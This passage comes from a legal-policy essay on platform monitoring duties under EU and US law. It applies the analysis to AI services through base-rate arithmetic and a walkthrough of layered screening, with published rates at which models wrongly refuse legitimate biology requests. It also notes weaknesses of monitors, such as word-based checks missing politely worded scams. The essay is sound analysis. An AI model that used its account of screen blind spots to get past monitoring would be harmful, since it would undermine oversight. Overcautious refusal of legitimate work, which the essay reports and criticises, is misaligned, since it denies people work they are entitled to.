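*Glawischnig-Piesczek* concerned a much smaller target, a Facebook user's comment beneath a shared news article about refugees' minimum income. An Austrian Green politician sued Facebook over the comment, which the Austrian courts found insulting and defamatory. She also wanted Facebook to remove identical and equivalent comments, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recounts in *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019).

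The Court held that a national court may order a host to remove identical content regardless of who posted it. An order can also cover equivalent content if the message is essentially unchanged and contains elements that the order specifies. Any differences in wording must be small enough that the host need not make an "independent assessment" and can rely on automated tools. The Court reasoned that a comment on a social network can spread quickly, that a court had already found this one illegal, and that searching for specified elements does not burden the host excessively.

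To find those copies, Facebook's software has to compare the specified text with what everyone posts. In *Scarlet* and *Netlog*, the Court had objected to the filter partly because it applied to all users. In the Facebook case, it accepted the same breadth because the target was narrow and someone else had done the legal assessment. On this approach, whether monitoring is general depends mainly on what the provider looks for, and less on whose content it searches.

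However, identical words do not always have the same legal effect. A newspaper may quote the insult to report the court case, and an automatic search will find that quotation as easily as a repetition of the insult. Stanford CIS (2019), a Stanford law school centre for internet policy, points out that the Court did not discuss when a filtering order is proportionate or compatible with fundamental rights. It also argues that courts may now be unable to require human review of a filter's decisions, because a reviewer would make the independent assessment that the Court ruled out.

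That would undermine the manual check of filter results that the Federal Court of Justice required of RapidShare. Separating questions of fact from questions of law can reconcile the two. An employee can tell in a minute whether a file contains *The Reader* or sleep research, which is a question of fact. Whether this copy of the film is a lawful private backup is a question of law that a host usually cannot answer. The German duty is easier to defend if it requires only the factual check.

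National courts also have the difficult task of defining what counts as equivalent. *Monitoring duties of platform operators* (Recent Developments in European Consumer Law, 2019) adds that small platforms seem to face the same duties as Facebook, even though defamatory comments spread more slowly and less widely on them.

### YouTube, Cyando and the pressure to filter

A music producer found recordings of the singer Sarah Brightman on YouTube, and the Federal Court of Justice referred the resulting dispute to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg in 2018. The Court of Justice decided it in June 2021 together with a case against Cyando, which ran the file host Uploaded, where the publisher Elsevier had found its medical textbooks. Uploaded worked much as RapidShare had, but it paid uploaders up to 40 euros for 1,000 downloads.

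The Court held that a platform does not itself make a work public merely because a user uploads it. It does so, and infringes in its own right, if its operator does more than provide the platform. For example, the operator might leave a specific copy online after learning that it is illegal, or deliberately encourage piracy, such as through its business model. The same applies if the operator knows or ought to know that users generally share protected works illegally, and still does not adopt the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator.

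For the liability exemption, by contrast, the Court considered whether the operator knew of specific illegal content. Automatic indexing, a search function and recommendations do not give an operator that knowledge. The Court also accepted, on certain conditions, the German rule that a rights holder can obtain an order against an interferer only if the violation recurs after a notice.

This ruling does not formally oblige a host to monitor, but a host that knows piracy is common on its service and takes no technical measures against it risks paying damages as an infringer. The host's easiest protection is to install a filter before anyone reports a particular work. The words "de facto" in recital 30 seem to describe this kind of indirect pressure, although the recital came later and the Court did not consider it.

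On 2 June 2022 the Federal Court of Justice applied the ruling and replaced interferer liability with direct liability for platforms of this kind. A host that neglects its duties may now owe damages, whereas RapidShare faced only an order to stop. The court also held that tools that only help rights holders find and report existing copies are not enough. RapidShare's deletion tool was a tool of this type. The court sent the cases back to the appeal courts for further findings.

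### Upload filters that must spare lawful uploads

In 2019 the EU legislature wrote a filtering duty into copyright law. *Between Filters and Fundamental Rights* explains that Article 17 of the Copyright Directive makes content-sharing platforms directly liable for users' uploads unless they make "best efforts" to obtain permission and to keep specific works off the service. Article 17 does not apply to cloud storage that people use for their own files. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the central part of the duty. According to the summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union (2022), Poland argued that platforms could comply only through automatic filtering.

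The judges agreed that platforms would in practice have to check uploads in advance, and that many could do so only with automatic tools. They also agreed that this restricts freedom of expression. They nevertheless upheld Article 17 in April 2022 because of its limits:

- A filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads is incompatible with freedom of expression. The Court cited *Scarlet* and *Netlog* for this.
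- The platform has to act only on works about which rights holders have supplied the relevant information.
- It need not block an upload if it would have to make an independent assessment to find it unlawful, a limit the Court took from *Glawischnig-Piesczek*.
- Users may quote, criticise and parody protected works. If the platform blocks them wrongly, they can complain, and a person must review the decision.

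*Poland* gives lawful users more protection than the 2013 German ruling did, which tolerated the deletion of some lawful backups. The comparison is not exact, because the Court's main concern in *Poland* was public debate, and a backup that nobody else sees contributes little to it. Still, *Poland* makes it harder for a court to accept the loss of lawful content without asking how much is lost.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, objects that the Court avoided the main issue of whether automated tools can ever meet this standard. A filter can recognise a song in a video but cannot reliably detect whether the video is a parody. The ruling gives platforms no threshold for deciding when a match is clear enough to block.

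### Russmedia and checks before publication

*Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) concerns an advertisement that an unidentified person placed on the Romanian site publi24.ro on 1 August 2018. The advertisement falsely stated that a woman was offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia, which owns the site, removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A first court awarded her 7,000 euros, a second found that Russmedia was merely a host, and a third asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for guidance.

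Russmedia had complied with the ordinary hosting rules, but in December 2025 the Court decided the case under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It held that Russmedia was a controller of the woman's data, meaning it helped decide why and how the data would be used. Woods (2025) explains in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* that the judges relied partly on terms of use that let Russmedia copy, modify and pass on users' advertisements for its own purposes. Many other platforms have similar terms.

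Before publishing advertisements, the site must, as a controller, identify those containing sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish unless the advertiser can show explicit consent or another legal ground. It must also take measures to prevent other sites from copying such advertisements. According to passages collected in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-492/23*, the Court was this strict because it considered a violation very likely where someone advertises another person's sensitive data and the site allows anonymous posting. Anonymity had also counted against RapidShare.

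Russmedia could not rely on the E-Commerce Directive's liability exemption or its Article 15, because the directive excludes questions covered by data protection law. heise online's *The Russmedia ruling of the ECJ* points to a clause in the GDPR that seems to preserve the directive's rules, so each law appeared to give the other precedence. The Court gave priority to data protection law.

It also stated, in paragraph 132, that these duties are not general monitoring in any case, but Woods notes that it did not explain why. Unlike a search for known child abuse images, a search for sensitive data has no list of identified files to match against, so somebody may have to scan every advertisement. Keller (2026), in *In Russmedia Ruling, the GDPR Displaces Europe's Rules for Online Speech*, argues that the duty would be general under *L'Oréal*, because it probably covers every post, and also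 under *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, because the site must assess legality itself. MediaLaws' *Online platforms liability and the processing of sensitive data* takes the opposite view, that the judgment requires only targeted and proportionate safeguards.

Keller's reading fits the earlier cases better, but the opposing reading has some merit because a site can reduce the amount it has to scan. Publi24 has a section that appears to carry advertisements for sexual services, and the operator could verify the identity of everyone who posts there instead of reading every advertisement on the site. But sensitive data can appear in any section. Tech Policy Press' *Seven Arguments for Limiting Russmedia's Reach in European Courts* therefore doubts that a platform can find the worst content without monitoring much other content as well.

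The ruling's reach is uncertain. Woods points out that the Digital Services Act does not repeat the exclusion the Court relied on, although it leaves the GDPR unaffected. According to *The EU's Top Court Just Redrew the Lines*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance, Hamburg's data protection authority does not think platforms must vet everything posted from private accounts before publication.

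### Six questions to ask of a duty

The cases suggest six questions for judging whether a monitoring duty is lawful. The table applies them to four duties the Court has considered.

| Question | *Netlog* filter (2012) | *Glawischnig-Piesczek* order (2019) | Copyright Directive, Article 17 (2022) | *Russmedia* duty (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the target defined in advance? | No, it includes future works | Yes, one comment and close variants | Yes, works that rights holders identify | Only as a category, sensitive data |
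| Must the provider make its own legal judgment? | Yes | No | No | Yes, on consent and other grounds |
| Does the search cover all users? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in practice |
| For how long? | Without limit | The Court set no limit | As long as the service operates | As long as the service operates |
| Who pays? | The host alone | The Court did not discuss it | The platform, with allowance for its size and costs | The site |
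| Can a wrongly blocked user complain? | The Court did not discuss it | The Court did not discuss it | Yes, with human review | The Court did not discuss it |
| Did the Court accept the duty? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four duties involve searching everyone's content, yet the Court rejected only the *Netlog* filter, so covering all users no longer makes a duty general by itself. A duty's duration does not decide whether it is general either. The first two questions explain the results up to 2022. The Court accepted a duty when someone other than the provider had defined the target and the provider did not have to decide what was legal.

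*Russmedia* does not fit this pattern. Data protection may be a special field with its own rules, in which case the pattern still holds for copyright, defamation and most other subjects. Or the Court may have narrowed the meaning of "general", so that a search for a whole category of content can count as specific. Keller expects future claimants to argue for this second reading. Until the Court explains paragraph 132, the first reading seems safer, because the judges based their result on the GDPR and did not say they were departing from *Netlog*.

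The last three questions matter mainly for proportionality. A specific filter can still be excessive if it runs forever at a small company's expense, or if users cannot get a wrong decision reversed. Complaints deserve particular attention because they are the only one of the six points that helps someone the filter has already harmed.

Suppose a court orders a chatbot provider to stop the chatbot from repeating one false statement about a named person. The target is clear and a court has already made the legal judgment, so the order resembles the one against Facebook. A duty to detect every conversation in which someone seeks help with a weapon instead covers a category, and a model or an employee has to decide case by case whether a question about chemistry belongs to it. On the first two questions, that duty is closer to the *Netlog* filter. A duty to compare uploaded pictures with a list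 of known child abuse images is specific, even though the provider has to check every picture.

### Rulings in 2026

Much of the early litigation under the Digital Services Act has concerned issues other than monitoring duties. EU Law Analysis (2026) reports that Amazon, Zalando and several porn sites have challenged their designation as very large platforms, which brings extra obligations.

A more closely related judgment, of 16 June 2026, concerned two French rules. One required porn sites to verify users' ages, and the other stopped driving apps from relaying users' reports of certain roadside checks. Companies established in other member states challenged the rules, mainly arguing that only their home countries could regulate their services, according to SCL's *CJEU clarifies limits of platform neutrality and cross-border regulation* (2026). The Court allowed France some room to regulate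 them. In particular, Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Member States may* (2026) reports that states may prohibit navigation services from relaying information about roadside checks.

The French rules show that a duty can affect every user without requiring a service to examine much content. An age check applies to all visitors but does not require the site to read anything they write. The roadside rule covers reports from a place and period that the authorities choose, so an app can comply by switching off one function there and then.

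### The United States

American copyright law also does not impose a duty to monitor. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives hosts a safe harbour if they meet certain conditions, including removing infringing material after a notice. Under section 512(m), the safe harbour does not depend on a provider monitoring its service or looking for infringement.

Congress took the same approach to child abuse images, where the harm is far greater. Federal law requires a provider that learns of such material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes reports to the police. The statute expressly does not require providers to search for the material, though many large companies do so voluntarily, using hash matching.

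The reason lies partly in the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. It does not restrict a private company that searches its own servers for its own reasons. If a statute compelled the search, however, a court could treat the company as the government's agent. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), about drug tests that private railways carried out under federal regulations. A search of everyone's files without a warrant or any suspicion would then be hard to justify, and a judge might exclude the resulting evidence, which could help an offender escape conviction. Under the proportionality test, this is an objection to the measure's suitability as well as to its burden on users.

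In *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. Record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally, and argued that Cox should have disconnected repeat offenders. The justices ruled for Cox 9–0 on 25 March 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains that intent can be proved by showing either that the provider induced the infringement or that it sold a service tailored to it. A provider is not liable merely because it knows about infringement and continues the service.

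Sony could not rely on the 1998 act because, according to the Court, its safe harbour only creates defences and imposes no duties (Holland & Knight, 2026). This leaves the safe harbour with little purpose, since a provider that is not liable needs no defence. Nova Southeastern University's *Supreme Court Sends DMCA Safe Harbor to the Dustbin* reports that Cox's own lawyer conceded at the hearing that the safe harbour would not "do anything at all" in future. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the outcome. Cotropia and Gibson (2026), in *Getting Online Copyright Right*, accuse the majority of distorting the ordinary meaning of "intent".

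Under this standard, the distributor's letter about *The Reader* would probably not have made RapidShare liable for other people's later uploads. The distributor would have had to show that RapidShare encouraged piracy, perhaps by pointing to the rewards for popular files, or that it had built its service for piracy, which even the German courts did not find. But *Cox* concerns liability for copyright infringement and does not stop Congress from enacting a specific monitoring duty for another kind of harm.

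## What follows from most users being lawful

The rules in the European cases and in *Cox* mostly do not depend on how many users break the law. The Düsseldorf court's argument did depend on this, because the court assumed without figures that very few people misused RapidShare. AI companies now publish some figures about their services, and these make the same assumption about AI users plausible. But how far the rarity of misuse should limit a monitoring duty also depends on how much harm that misuse does.

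### What people do with chatbots

*How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of a representative sample of conversations. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, and roughly one in ten involved tutoring, according to the United Nations University's summary, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The same three topics still led in August 2026, when OpenAI's *From asking to doing* put the number of users at more than a billion.

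A conversation's topic is little guide to whether it is lawful, though, since a phishing email counts as writing. OpenAI's monthly usage data also exclude much of the misuse the company has found, because the sample omits deleted conversations and everything from accounts OpenAI has deactivated or banned (OpenAI, *Download data and methodology*). OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) also omits business accounts and the programming tool Codex, where help with hacking may be more common. The usage data show that most requests are ordinary, but we can't tell from them whether misuse occurs in one conversation in 1,000 or one in a million.

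### Bans and reports

Anthropic (2026), the company behind the chatbot Claude, reports in its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June. It had banned 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources*, a campaign page that repeats the company's numbers. This eightfold rise is very unlikely to mean that eight times as many people were committing crimes. Anthropic can also ban accounts for breaching its commercial terms or for using Claude from a region it does not serve. The hub gives neither a breakdown by reason nor the total number of accounts, so readers cannot calculate a rate of misuse from the count.

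In the same half-year, banned users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, about one in ten. A year earlier, Anthropic (2025) had reversed about 1,000 bans after 35,000 appeals, or 3%. The success rate of appeals can't be applied to all bans, because the appeals amount to only about 3.5% of the bans, and the people who did not appeal may have been guilty, unaware that they could appeal, or content to open another account. The 42,000 bans that Anthropic withdrew are therefore a minimum for the number of mistaken bans.

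The stated reason for a ban may also have little to do with the harm. In a declaration for a lawsuit involving OpenAI, Doe (2026) describes an email showing that the company had deactivated a man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. Doe complains that he had ChatGPT write psychological reports about Doe and sent them to Doe's friends and colleagues. This is one side's account, but if it is accurate, statistics based on ban reasons would include a weapons case but not the harassment.

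Some flags involve no wrongdoing. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These people may need help, but they are not misusing the service.

The number of reports of child sexual abuse material is a closer measure of crime. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the first half of 2026, up from 75,027 in the first half of 2025 and 947 in the first half of 2024 (Ars Technica's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*). The rise has several possible causes, including more users and better detection. OpenAI also explains in its notes on the 2025 figures that several reports can concern the same user or picture. Even at the mid-2025 rate of use,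 ChatGPT would handle about 450 billion messages in six months, so the 2026 figure amounts to roughly one report for every 3.6 million messages, counting only what OpenAI detected.

According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025. More than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse images in datasets for training AI models, and those reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim. Just over 182,000 of the rest involved people who possessed, made or tried to make abuse material with AI. Treating the total as a count of AI users' crimes would overstate the number of crimes about eightfold.

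### The exception: Grok's image editing

Researchers have measured misuse directly in one setting, the chatbot Grok, and found that it was not very rare. Grok is built into the social network X, where anyone can publicly ask it to edit a picture, and it posts the result in the same thread. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026. They could analyse 50,041 in which Grok had produced an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised pictures of real people made on request, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the 50,041.

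The reviewer could not verify consent. In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and without those cases the share is 2.94%. The researchers also counted only requests that Grok fulfilled, so the share of people who tried is probably higher.

Three per cent of image conversations is less than 0.1% of all the Grok conversations collected. The first figure is relevant to a duty to check image edits, and the second to a duty to read everything that people write to Grok. Most users are lawful by either measure, but a court should want to know the base rate, meaning the share of uses that are misuse, for the specific function a duty would cover.

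### Why most flags can be wrong

The base rate matters because of a simple piece of arithmetic. Precision is the share of flagged uses that really are misuse. If p is the base rate, r the share of misuse that a screen catches, and f the share of lawful uses that it flags by mistake, then

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

If a service hosts 100 million conversations and one in 10,000 is misuse, 10,000 conversations are misuse and 99,990,000 are lawful. A screen that catches 95% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful conversations would flag 9,500 conversations correctly and 99,990 wrongly. More than nine in ten flags would therefore concern somebody who did nothing wrong, a precision of about 9%.

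When dangerous conversations are rare, even an accurate screen may flag more lawful conversations than dangerous ones. OpenAI compares this problem to testing for rare diseases in a footnote. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false positives because a screen that never flags a lawful conversation would miss too many dangerous ones.

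In the Grok data, the reviewer confirmed 58% of the 2,643 conversations that the AI model flagged, even though the model wrongly flagged about 2.3% of the conversations that did not warrant it. That confirmation rate is tolerable for a first check. But if only one conversation in 10,000 warranted a flag, the same error rates would mean that only about one flag in 240 was right.

A second check can greatly improve precision. Suppose a second model or an employee reviews everything the first screen flagged, and keeps 90% of the correct flags but only 1% of the wrong ones. That leaves 8,550 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones, so precision rises from 9% to about 90%. However, the two checks together catch 85.5% of misuse, down from 95% with the first screen alone.

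This result assumes that the two checks' errors are independent, meaning that a lawful conversation the first check wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is often unrealistic. The first check's 99,990 false flags will include virologists asking about viruses, security engineers testing their own networks and novelists writing about a poisoning, and a second model trained on similar examples will tend to make the same mistakes. If the second check keeps 30% of the false flags instead of 1%, about 30,000 remain, and precision is 22%. A provider that quotes the second check's error rate should therefore measure it on conversations that the first check has already flagged.

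Two checks can also miss the same misuse. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone on a user's behalf. The agents refused openly malicious tasks, such as posting an insult or a threat, far more often than covert tasks with harmless-looking instructions, such as online fraud. The experiment measured refusals, and screening systems may behave differently. But any check that relies on alarming words will miss a politely worded scam, and so will a second check of the same kind.

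A second check is more useful when the person doing it has different information. An employee who can see that an account belongs to a university hospital may clear a conversation that looks alarming on its own. The Federal Court of Justice had a similar reason for requiring RapidShare's staff to look at what the title filter found. A precision of 9% strengthens the case for requiring human review at AI services, because closing every flagged account automatically would mostly punish lawful users. A delay while someone looks at the conversation may be acceptable.

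### Rare misuse can still be worth looking for

The arithmetic so far supports the Düsseldorf court's view. But airports search every passenger's bag without suspecting any particular passenger, and few people see this as an accusation against travellers in general. The searches are acceptable because a single bomb would do so much damage.

A few users of AI services have also harmed a very large number of people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that used Claude against more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters took data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse", so they can't be used to estimate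 how common misuse is.

This argument needs a calculation of its own. Let H be the harm that each catch prevents, c the cost of screening one use, and E the harm of a wrong flag. Screening does more good than harm when

p × r × H > c + (1 − p) × f × E

The left side is the average harm prevented per conversation. The right side is the cost of screening a conversation plus the average harm per conversation to lawful users. This example keeps r at 0.95 and f at 0.001, and assumes that screening a conversation costs a tenth of a cent and a wrong flag does $10 of harm. These numbers are illustrative. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, screening 100 million conversations costs $100,000, and the wrong flags do another $1 million of harm. Screening catches 9,500 cases of misuse, so the total is about $116 per catch. Screening is worthwhile if an average catch prevents more harm than that.

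The next table repeats the calculation for other base rates. It also shows what happens if a wrong flag does $1,000 of harm, as it might if the provider closed an account that someone needs for work.

| Base rate | Wrong flags per catch | Harm a catch must prevent, if a wrong flag costs $10 | The same, if a wrong flag costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100 | 0.03 | $0.38 | $34 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 | $116 | $10,500 |
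| 1 in a million | 1,050 | $11,600 | $1.05 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1.05 million | $11.6 million | $1.05 billion |

The harm that misuse must cause to justify monitoring rises roughly in proportion to how rare the misuse is. It also rises almost in proportion to the harm a wrong flag does, which the provider can reduce by refusing a request instead of closing the account.

### Four kinds of harm

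Copyright is the weakest reason to screen private chats. A chatbot that recites a few pages of a novel to one person costs the publisher very little, surely less than $116. One upload to RapidShare could cost far more because many people could download it. If 1,000 people downloaded a film and 100 of them would otherwise have paid $10 for it, the loss was $1,000. So a filter could have been worthwhile even if nearly all users were lawful, which supports the Hamburg court's focus on downloads.

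Fraud does more harm per case, since one victim can lose thousands of dollars, but it is harder to recognise. Suppose a screen for scams catches only half of them and wrongly flags 1% of lawful conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 involves a scam, each catch would have to prevent about $2,000 of loss to justify the screening. That is realistic for an elaborate investment scam but doubtful for a single dishonest message, which may never deceive anyone. A duty to screen for "fraud" in general would cover both.

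The case for screening sexual images of real people is strong, at least on a service like Grok. At a base rate of 3%, screening is worthwhile if each catch prevents 38 cents of harm. Even if the screen wrongly flags 2.3% of lawful edits, as the model in the Grok study did, the threshold is only about $8. No reasonable estimate of the harm to someone whose altered picture appears in public is that low. Fontana and colleagues cite interviews with 75 people about image-based sexual abuse, which found isolation and a sense of existential threat among its effects. Their own data suggest that nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals, although the AI model that sorted targets by public role was right only about half the time.

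Monitoring only users who have already given the provider a reason is worth doing, but it is less effective than checking every edit, so it would not make a wider duty unnecessary. In the Grok data, 839 users accounted for the 1,526 confirmed cases, and 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56% of the cases. As a rough estimate, stopping each user after the first case would have prevented at most 687 cases, or 45%. The true share may be higher, since the researchers saw only a sample of each user's conversations, but a user banned by X can also open a new account.

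Help with mass-casualty weapons is at the other extreme. The harm could be enormous, and nobody has a usable base rate. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, Anthropic's 2026 report includes five case studies of biological research, all with possible peaceful uses. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes one in which the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to spread more easily and evade immunity. Whether this was misuse is debatable. People who want to build a weapon seldom apply for a research grant, but a published method for making a virus more dangerous could help somebody else. A statistic that counted the request as either a prevented attack or a harmless mistake would be badly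 wrong.

### How far the calculation can be trusted

For weapons, H is largely a guess, and whether screening is justified depends on it. Suppose an attack would do $10 billion of damage, and one caught request in 1,000 would otherwise have led to an attack. H is then $10 million, which at one misuse in a billion is slightly too little to justify screening. If one caught request in 100 would have led to an attack, H is $100 million and screening is easily justified. Nobody can say which figure is closer. Many of the people a provider turns away might have failed anyway, and others may download a model that nobody monitors. Both possibilities lower H.

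Uncertainty about H matters more for some duties than for others. Estimates of H could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the answer for Grok's image edits or for a few recited pages of a novel. The calculation is most useful in cases like these, where it gives a clear answer despite poor data. Where it doesn't, a legislature should at least state what it assumes about H, so that others can check the assumption against tests of what the models can do.

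A related worry is that a tiny probability of a vast harm can justify any screen. If H has no upper limit, even a screen that reads all the world's private messages for signs of a catastrophic plot passes. This is a serious flaw in the argument from severity, and multiplying more carefully does not remove it. A court can limit the problem by requiring evidence that the harm could come about through the service in question. It can also consider unlikely harms from the screening itself. A million wrongly flagged conversations may include one with a scientist whose vaccine would have stopped an epidemic, and it would be biased to ignore that possibility while counting the imagined attack. The court can also ask whether a narrower screen, such as one for a short list of dangerous pathogens, would prevent nearly as much harm with far fewer wrong flags.

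The last objection is that the harm of having a stranger read a private conversation can't be reduced to a sum such as $10. An average also doesn't show who bears the harm. Wrong flags will fall repeatedly on virologists, security researchers and others whose lawful work resembles misuse, while most people never notice the screening. Everyone else's loss of privacy is even harder to include in c. EU law reflects part of this objection, since its ban on general monitoring applies however large the benefits would be.

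The third step of the proportionality test requires a court to weigh the burden on some people against the rights of others, such as a woman whose photograph has been altered. A judge who refuses to put numbers on either side still has to decide which weighs more, and may overlook that when most users are lawful, even a screen with a low error rate can be wrong in nine of every ten flags. The calculation is safest as a minimum requirement. If a duty does more harm than good even when the harm of each wrong flag is valued at only $10, it is very hard to defend as proportionate. A duty that meets this requirement may still be disproportionate because of what it does to the people it wrongly flags.

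## How AI services are screened, and whether the court's objections to filters still hold

Whether the Düsseldorf court's objections to filters apply to an AI service depends on what the service does after each flag. The court considered measures that deleted files or blocked people outright. A screen that is wrong in nine of every ten flags would be intolerable if every flag closed an account, but AI services now run several checks in a row, and many flags lead to something milder, such as a second check or an answer from a weaker model.

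### One request through a current service

Suppose a doctoral student uploads a photograph of a cell culture to a chatbot and asks why a respiratory virus grows poorly in it. Nearly everyone who asks this is doing ordinary research, but the answer might also help someone who wants a weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes most of the checks such a request would go through. Companies arrange these checks in different orders, and some services lack a few.

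Before the model runs, the provider looks up the account and can check its country, any earlier flags, whether the user is probably under 18, and whether the account belongs to an organisation the provider has vetted. The result determines which rules apply. For example, if OpenAI rates an account as higher-risk, its model refuses a broader range of security requests. The student has an ordinary account with no earlier flags, so the standard rules apply.

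Hash matching compares the photograph of the culture dish with a list of known child abuse images and returns either a match or no match. The photograph isn't on the list, so it passes. A newly generated image would not be on the list either.

Next, a fast classifier determines the topic. OpenAI's classifier only checks whether the conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and if it does, passes it to a slower, more thorough model. It passes on the student's question but not a request for a cake recipe.

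As a separate safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse dangerous biology requests. The model works from the whole conversation, including the photograph, and might refuse, give only general advice or answer in full.

While the model writes, further classifiers monitor the numbers it computes internally and can pause the text before the student reads it. A model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner then compares the answer with a list of threats and releases or blocks it. OpenAI gives its more permissive settings for such lab work only to vetted organisations, and its examples of restricted help include troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment, so the student will probably get no answer. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, go to a less capable model, Opus 5, which answers instead.

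The last checks come after the model answers. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude writes a short assessment after each of its responses. The assessment records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. At OpenAI, accounts that cross a risk threshold go to further automated review and sometimes to staff. Repeated attempts to get an answer to a question about a virus could count towards that risk, though asking once would hardly matter. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, suggest that the user apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban it.

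### Published error rates and costs

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers trained one classifier for prompts and another for outputs, using written rules about what to allow and block. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

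*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a screening system that saves computing by running a quick check first. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the numbers inside the main model, scores every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a separate classifier. Anthropic ran this system in the background for a month without letting it block anyone. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. It needed 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation used. If that generation added about a quarter to the computing needed to run the model, as it did in 2025, the new one adds less than 1%.

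The 0.05% refusal rate includes correct refusals, so wrong refusals can't exceed that share of traffic. The rate is about an eighth of the 2025 figure, but only about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their own version of the older system.

Other tests cover only biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, sorted requests into harmful and benign, then used them to test GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards in place. *BioFirewall* (2026) gave three Claude models biological sequences to screen, some of toxins and some harmless, and counted how often each model refused to engage.

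| Safeguard | Refused or flagged | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | 0.05% | All traffic in one month |
| 2025 classifiers (*Constitutional Classifiers*) | 0.38 points more than before | A sample of all conversations |
| Fable 5's self-assessment (Zhang and colleagues) | 1%, flagged but not blocked | Harmless conversations |
| GPT-6 Astra's trained refusal (OpenAI) | 2.2% | Harmless biology requests in OpenAI's test |
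| GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards (OpenAI) | 4.7% | Benign requests in SecureBio's test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (*BioFirewall*) | 6.6% | Harmless sequences |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (*BioFirewall*) | 37.6% | Harmless sequences |

Wrongful refusals are much more common for people whose work resembles misuse. At a rate of 2.2%, a biologist who sends 20 harmless requests a day would be wrongly refused every two or three days, and at 4.7% almost every day. Test requests tend to be harder than everyday ones, so the real rate is probably lower. Still, the 0.05% rate for all traffic is a poor guide to how often this biologist would be refused.

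Stricter screening can also block more harmless requests. In SecureBio's test, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 4.7%. If one biology request in 10,000 were harmful and real requests resembled those in the test, Astra would refuse about 2,200 more harmless requests than Sol for each additional harmful one it refused. That many wrongful refusals may be justified to prevent help with a biological weapon, but almost no lesser harm would justify them.

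Providers can sometimes refuse fewer harmless sequences without catching significantly fewer hazardous ones. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins and Sonnet 5 refused 82.8%, a difference within the margin of error, but Opus 4.8 refused less than a fifth as many harmless sequences. A provider that used Sonnet 5 would have trouble with the necessity step of the proportionality test, because a less restrictive measure with a similar effect exists. However, *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal doesn't prove that the model recognised a hazard.

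### Keywords, whole subjects and context

The table sets each measure that the Düsseldorf court rejected beside its closest AI counterpart.

| Rejected measure | The court's objection | AI counterpart | Does the objection still hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
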